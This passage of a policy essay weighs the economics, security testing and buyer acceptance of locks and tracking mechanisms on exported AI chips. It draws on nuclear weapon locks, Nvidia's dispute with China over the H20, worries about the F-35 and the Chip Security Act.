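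A state might need only a few nuclear warheads and would value each one enormously, so a warhead lock has to make the first unlocking as difficult as possible, and the cost of repeating the work hardly matters. A chip lock can still be useful after the first chip is unlocked if the ten-thousandth is still expensive to unlock. The PAL is therefore a poor guide to the cost of unlocking each additional chip, which is the most important figure for chip locks, because no weapon designer needed to make a thief bear a separate cost for each of 100,000 warheads.

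Ansari's view that a state could not economically open thousands of chips one by one is a claim that *c* is high. This is plausible if unlocking a chip means altering its circuits. If each chip needed a day on a specialised machine and the state had 100 of these machines, unlocking 100,000 chips would take 1,000 days, nearly their whole working life. But a signing key stolen from a careless maker, a repeatable firmware flaw or a weakness planted during design would bring *c* close to zero, even if the lock resisted physical attack well.

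Tamper response can also make unlocking unprofitable by destroying chips. Suppose research costs $100 million and each attempt to unlock a chip costs $20,000, so trying to unlock 100,000 chips costs $2.1 billion. If every attempt works, the state gets chips worth $3 billion and gains $900 million. If half the attempts destroy the chip, it gets 50,000 working chips worth $1.5 billion and loses $600 million.

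O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the designs so that one break would expose only some of the chips. This helps, but a few designs may not be enough. If the 100,000 chips came in four designs, each needing its own $100 million of research to break, a cheap attack would still be profitable, because each group of 25,000 chips would be worth $750 million. With these figures, it would take about 30 designs to make the research unprofitable.

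This calculation leaves out a state's particular reasons for wanting the chips. A government that cannot buy more chips might value each one at $100,000, and then even the $40,000 method would be profitable once it had about 1,700 of them. If a single chip would let it copy a rival's most powerful model, it might spend the whole $100 million on that chip. The calculation also leaves out the penalties for being caught, which could deter a state that would otherwise profit.

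### What would settle the question

Nobody has published good estimates of *F* and *c* for a protected AI chip. Open attack trials could supply them. Well-funded teams would try to defeat the hardware, and the organisers would publish how much the teams spent, how long they took and how many chips they ruined. The organisers could keep the methods confidential until the maker had fixed the flaws.

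Current testing falls far short of this. Security academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that hardware companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When the study appeared in July 2025, Nvidia had no programme to reward people for reporting flaws, and companies that did have one seldom paid more than $100,000. Petrie's secret project would have about 10,000 times that amount to spend.

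Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap computers, set a small precedent for an open trial when it offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its new RP2350 chip. Several entrants succeeded, and the company published the results in January 2025. A trial for AI chips would need much more money and a different measure of success. A team can show that a break is possible with one chip, but would need hundreds to show whether breaking them gets cheaper with practice. The organisers would also need to test how well the maker and the licence issuer guard their keys, since a thief who had those keys would not need to break the enclosure.

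If a team succeeded, a state would not have to spend more than the team did to get the same result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a state might have more money, more time or secret techniques. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge the strongest enclosures. CNAS wants the American government to draw on its intelligence agencies' experience of defending hardware. But a government that could already break the security of a rival's chips would have good reason to keep that secret.

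The trials would be most useful before mass production. A maker can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that fixing one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

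## Whether owners and host governments will accept the lock

A chip lock could withstand every attack in testing and still fail because nobody would buy the chip. The designers of PALs never faced this problem, because the American armed forces could complain about the locks but couldn't get their bombs from another supplier. AI chips are sold to companies, which can refuse to buy them, and a host government can refuse on a company's behalf. Buyers will probably accept a lock only if they gain something from it or have no good alternative, and events since 2025 offer some evidence on both.

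### China and the H20

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The American government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia in mid-July that sales could resume. Reuters reported that Chinese demand was strong enough for Nvidia to order 300,000 more from its manufacturer. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

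In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia told investors that month that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles cleared. It sold about $50 million. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition inside China.

It is hard to tell how much the fear of tracking contributed. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. China also wanted to build up its own chipmakers. A social-media account linked to Chinese state television complained that the H20 was neither safe nor advanced. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders were offended when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip.

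Even so, a proposal in Congress was enough to give a foreign regulator grounds to suspect a chip that its maker said had no tracking function. Some of the commercial cost of a mandate may therefore come before it is enacted. The host government refused the chips, although many of the companies that would have owned them had been eager to buy them.

### Nvidia's stand on kill switches

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied to both governments in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and compared such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to features such as those for finding a lost phone, because the owner chooses whether to use them.

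Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in saying this, since it was trying to reassure Chinese customers and head off American legislation. But the security argument does not depend on Nvidia's motives, because anyone who stole or destroyed a licence issuer's keys could do serious damage to data centres run by honest operators.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power, and the tool had previously been optional for customers. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use its records in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Bloomberg described the move as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc,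 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

The company was under pressure at the time, with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about to face questions in Congress about how its chips were reaching China. On 3 December he told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers containing the chips into the country, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

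Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The location verification tool relies on signed statements that only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips support. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and they cannot show who is renting a chip remotely.

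This is consistent with what Reber wrote about kill switches, because the tool reports on a chip but cannot stop it. Nvidia's leverage comes from deciding who gets the next shipment. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply, and that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose their customers' names and needs before it allocates any chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

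These companies may not like the conditions. Nvidia also reportedly told cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction that "It will definitely hurt business". But a company that rents out Nvidia chips would have little to rent if it refused the conditions.

### How far Chinese chips offer an alternative

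China could turn down the H20 partly because Huawei, its leading chip designer, already had a comparable chip. According to its specifications, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, could do about five times as many calculations a second as the H20. But the H20 moved data in and out of memory about 25 percent faster, which matters more when running a finished model than when training one.

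Huawei competed with Nvidia's best products by using more chips to make up for weaker ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading system with 72, but used almost four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power stations can accept that, but it also has to make enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, enough for perhaps two of the largest clusters.

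Software was another obstacle, because developers have spent years writing AI programs for Nvidia's chips, and adapting them to another company's chips takes work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

These figures are more than a year old, and Huawei planned to increase production sharply in 2026. But Chinese buyers still smuggle American chips, and they rent so many in other countries that the Commerce Department introduced a rule in November 2026 to restrict such rentals. This suggests that Chinese chips are still too few or too weak to meet demand, though it doesn't show which.

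Legal chip sales to China have shrunk for reasons on both the American and Chinese sides. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)).

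Outside China, Huawei offered little competition in 2025. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later without explanation. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei was trying to sell a few thousand older chips in Thailand and the Gulf, with little success.

### European worries about the F-35

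An exported F-35 fighter, like an exported chip, belongs to its foreign buyer, unlike the American bombs kept in NATO countries. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, while Trump was demanding Greenland from Denmark. European politicians and newspapers began to ask whether Washington could switch off European F-35s remotely. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted supporting his country's purchase of the jets.

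Nobody produced evidence of a kill switch in the F-35. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied there was one, as did officials in Belgium and Switzerland. But a seller's denial does little to convince a buyer who already distrusts the seller, and a buyer cannot easily check without the full source code.

Critics had a stronger case about the F-35's dependence on the United States, which no one seriously disputed. The aircraft needs American software updates and spare parts from a shared supply system. It also needs frequently updated data files to help it recognise enemy radars, which most foreign operators rely on American facilities to produce. Without this support, an F-35 would still fly, but it would become less useful in combat and harder to repair, much as if it had an operating licence that expired gradually and on no fixed date.

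Governments responded in different ways:

- Portugal's defence minister said in March 2025 that American unpredictability would count in the choice of the country's next fighter.
- Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s.
- Spain ruled the aircraft out in August in favour of European designs.
- Belgium, Denmark and Britain, which already operated F-35s, all announced plans to buy more.

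Denmark ordered another sixteen F-35s in October 2025, even though its dispute with Washington over Greenland was unresolved. Britain's twelve F-35As are meant to carry American nuclear bombs, so Britain would depend on American support for the aircraft and an American code for the bomb.

The sample is small, and each country had several reasons for its decision, including price, jobs and the performance of rival aircraft. But the countries that bought more had already paid for training, hangars and spare parts, while Spain and Portugal had not. This suggests that existing customers stay even when their dependence alarms them, and that the prospect of dependence may put off new ones. A data centre replaces its chips every few years, so it has more chances than an air force to change supplier.

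### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the mechanisms the Commerce Department could require. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that all its chips are accounted for, and it does not require the chip to sign anything.

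Rehman quotes the committee text's main deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Final rule, including reports of failed checks and suspected tampering | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Two years after the bill becomes law |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after that assessment |

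If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. An earlier version, from May 2025, allowed only 180 days for the first step. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the audit provision, because an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back in time for the visit, an opportunity the smuggler in the Malaysian case needed only once.

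None of the listed mechanisms disables a chip. In June, the bill's sponsor offered a later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It states that nothing in it should be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a feature that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This is not an outright ban on kill switches, since the department would keep its other powers over exports, but the bill itself would not create an operating licence.

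The June version is also weaker in some places. The committee text required a provision on reporting failed checks and tampering, while the June version says only that the rule "may include" one. The June version also would not apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States, so the American government would be asking foreign owners to accept a check that it did not impose on owners at home.

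The June version would also require the Commerce Department, as part of its assessment of stronger mechanisms, to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. The department would have to assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without the required mechanisms. The drafters evidently expected that a mandate might become unworkable if buyers could get chips elsewhere.

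By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve attaching it and two related measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of his endorsement on 3 December. The leaders of both chambers had already agreed and expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text has not yet appeared, so it is uncertain how closely it will follow the March or June version.

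The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act would affect how much choice buyers have. As Faisal explains, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. China's consent to a mechanism on those chips would then hardly matter, because Nvidia could not sell them there. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. If it slowed Huawei's production, third countries would have fewer alternatives to American chips.

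### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, doubted in March 2026 whether the bill's tracking mandates were feasible and called them "new" and "untested". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsored the bill, says Nvidia privately disagreed. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review in November of that year that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

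Foster's account is one side's memory of private talks, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia later demanded location checks from its customers, which supports him on feasibility, since a company would be unlikely to do that if it thought the checks could not work. The association could still be right that nobody has tested them across millions of chips, or against owners who are trying to cheat.

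Chipmakers probably always had a commercial objection to a mandate as well as a technical one. A mandate may reduce sales even if the technology works perfectly, and the Chinese regulator's reaction to the H20 gave chipmakers reason to worry about that. Sales could fall further if buyers expect stricter rules. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to a PAL than anything in the Chip Security Act, and a foreign buyer deciding whether to accept tracking now may wonder whether a licence requirement will follow.

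### Buyers who want a mechanism

Some buyers have their own reasons to want a more secure chip. A leading AI laboratory's most valuable property is its model weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. In May 2024 OpenAI called for hardware protections that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an approved chip. The laboratory would send the decryption key only to a chip that passed remote attestation, and the chip would decrypt the weights inside protected memory, where the data centre's staff should not be able to read them.

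Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature. The laboratory benefits because it holds the key, as the United States does with its own bombs. It would have much less reason to welcome an operating licence that let someone else interrupt its training runs.

Ordinary data centres may accept reporting tools because they are useful. Nvidia offers its Fleet Intelligence tool for free and promotes it as a way to monitor the health of chips across many sites, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Lenders might also want such tools, because cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars against their AI chips since 2023 and lenders would presumably like to know that the chips are still in the data centre.

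Other companies would accept a mechanism to get more chips. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, now needs American licences to ship advanced chips there. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the new rules were time-consuming and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to install the tracking tool helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it."

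Governments have made similar bargains. In November 2025 the United States authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Neither country could have got as many chips of that quality from anyone else.

### Easier export terms

Supporters of chip mechanisms want to make this kind of exchange routine. A July 2025 draft of the bill, filed with the House Rules Committee, said the mechanisms could let more partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The June 2026 version would have the Commerce Department recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms.

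rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, works out an example. Under rules from early 2025, which the government abandoned that May, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Burga would have cut this to 200 in countries where smuggling was likely, but kept the old limit for chips with certified security features. At his price of about $25,000 a chip, a company that accepted the features could buy an extra $37.5 million worth a year. He would not have offered the same terms to China or Russia, because he thought a determined state might defeat the protections.

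A rough calculation shows why most companies would take this offer. Suppose the security features include an operating licence, and the company fears that Washington will refuse to renew it. If it would otherwise get only 200 chips, then 1,700 locked ones are worth more on average unless:

chance of losing them all > 1 − 200 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 88%

If a Chinese supplier could provide the equivalent of 1,000 unlocked chips, the threshold would fall to about 41 percent. With 1,600, it would be 6 percent, and even mild distrust of Washington could lead a buyer to refuse. The calculation gives every lost chip the same weight. A defence ministry might refuse at a much lower risk, because it would be most likely to lose its chips in a crisis, when it needed them most.

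The United States tried a bargain of this sort in the 1990s, and it failed within a few years. The Clipper chip, which Reber cited in his post, encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with keys split between two federal agencies. The government offered easier export terms for products that used the chip. Foreign customers had little reason to want encryption that the American government could read, and anyone could get other encryption software. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could evade the system by guessing a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Few people outside the government bought the devices.

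Burga points to a more encouraging precedent from 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted sensitive data from some export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The major American cloud providers now advertise that they meet this standard. But customers kept their own keys, while the Clipper chip gave users' keys to the government. The precedent therefore supports attestation for a laboratory's own use more than a licence that the US government could withhold.

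This is also where the comparison with the American military is weakest. The services came to accept PALs because locked weapons could be spread across more sites, and a foreign company may likewise accept a mechanism because it can then buy more chips. But Kennedy ordered the locks before the services had accepted them, and the officers who depended on the codes were on the same side as the people who would release them. A foreign government can't be sure that the people who control its chip licences are on its side. Denmark kept buying F-35s from a president who was demanding its territory, but F-35s, unlike chips locked this way, don't stop working when a licence expires.

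### What sales figures could show

The best evidence would be what buyers do after a mandate takes effect. Under the Chip Security Act, useful figures would probably start to appear in 2028. Total sales would be a poor guide because, while demand exceeds supply, someone else will buy any tracked chip that one buyer refuses, and Nvidia will sell just as many. Following each country's purchases would be more informative, since it could show whether those that stop buying American chips turn to Huawei or another supplier.

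The June version would let the Commerce Department require different mechanisms in different regions, which could show how much each one reduces the American share of new AI chips. Suppose that share falls from 90 to 80 percent in countries that must use location signals, and from 90 to 86 percent in similar countries where audits are enough. Location signals would then seem to have reduced the share by about six percentage points more than audits did. But the department would probably impose the stricter rules where it most suspected smuggling, so the two groups of countries might not be similar. Some of the lost customers could also be smugglers' front companies, and losing them would mean the mechanism was working.

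Prices would help distinguish these explanations. If honest buyers dislike tracking, they should pay more for an equivalent chip without it, including on the second-hand market. If only smugglers mind, the price difference should be small in countries with little smuggling. Researchers would need to follow prices and purchases for several years, because buyers who accept tracking while Huawei has few chips to sell might switch to Huawei once it has plenty.

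Even good figures from the Chip Security Act would cover only audits, attestations and tracking. They would show little about how buyers would react to a chip that stops working when an American office declines to renew its licence. If Congress passed Foster's planned bill, sales after it took effect would be the first real evidence of that reaction.
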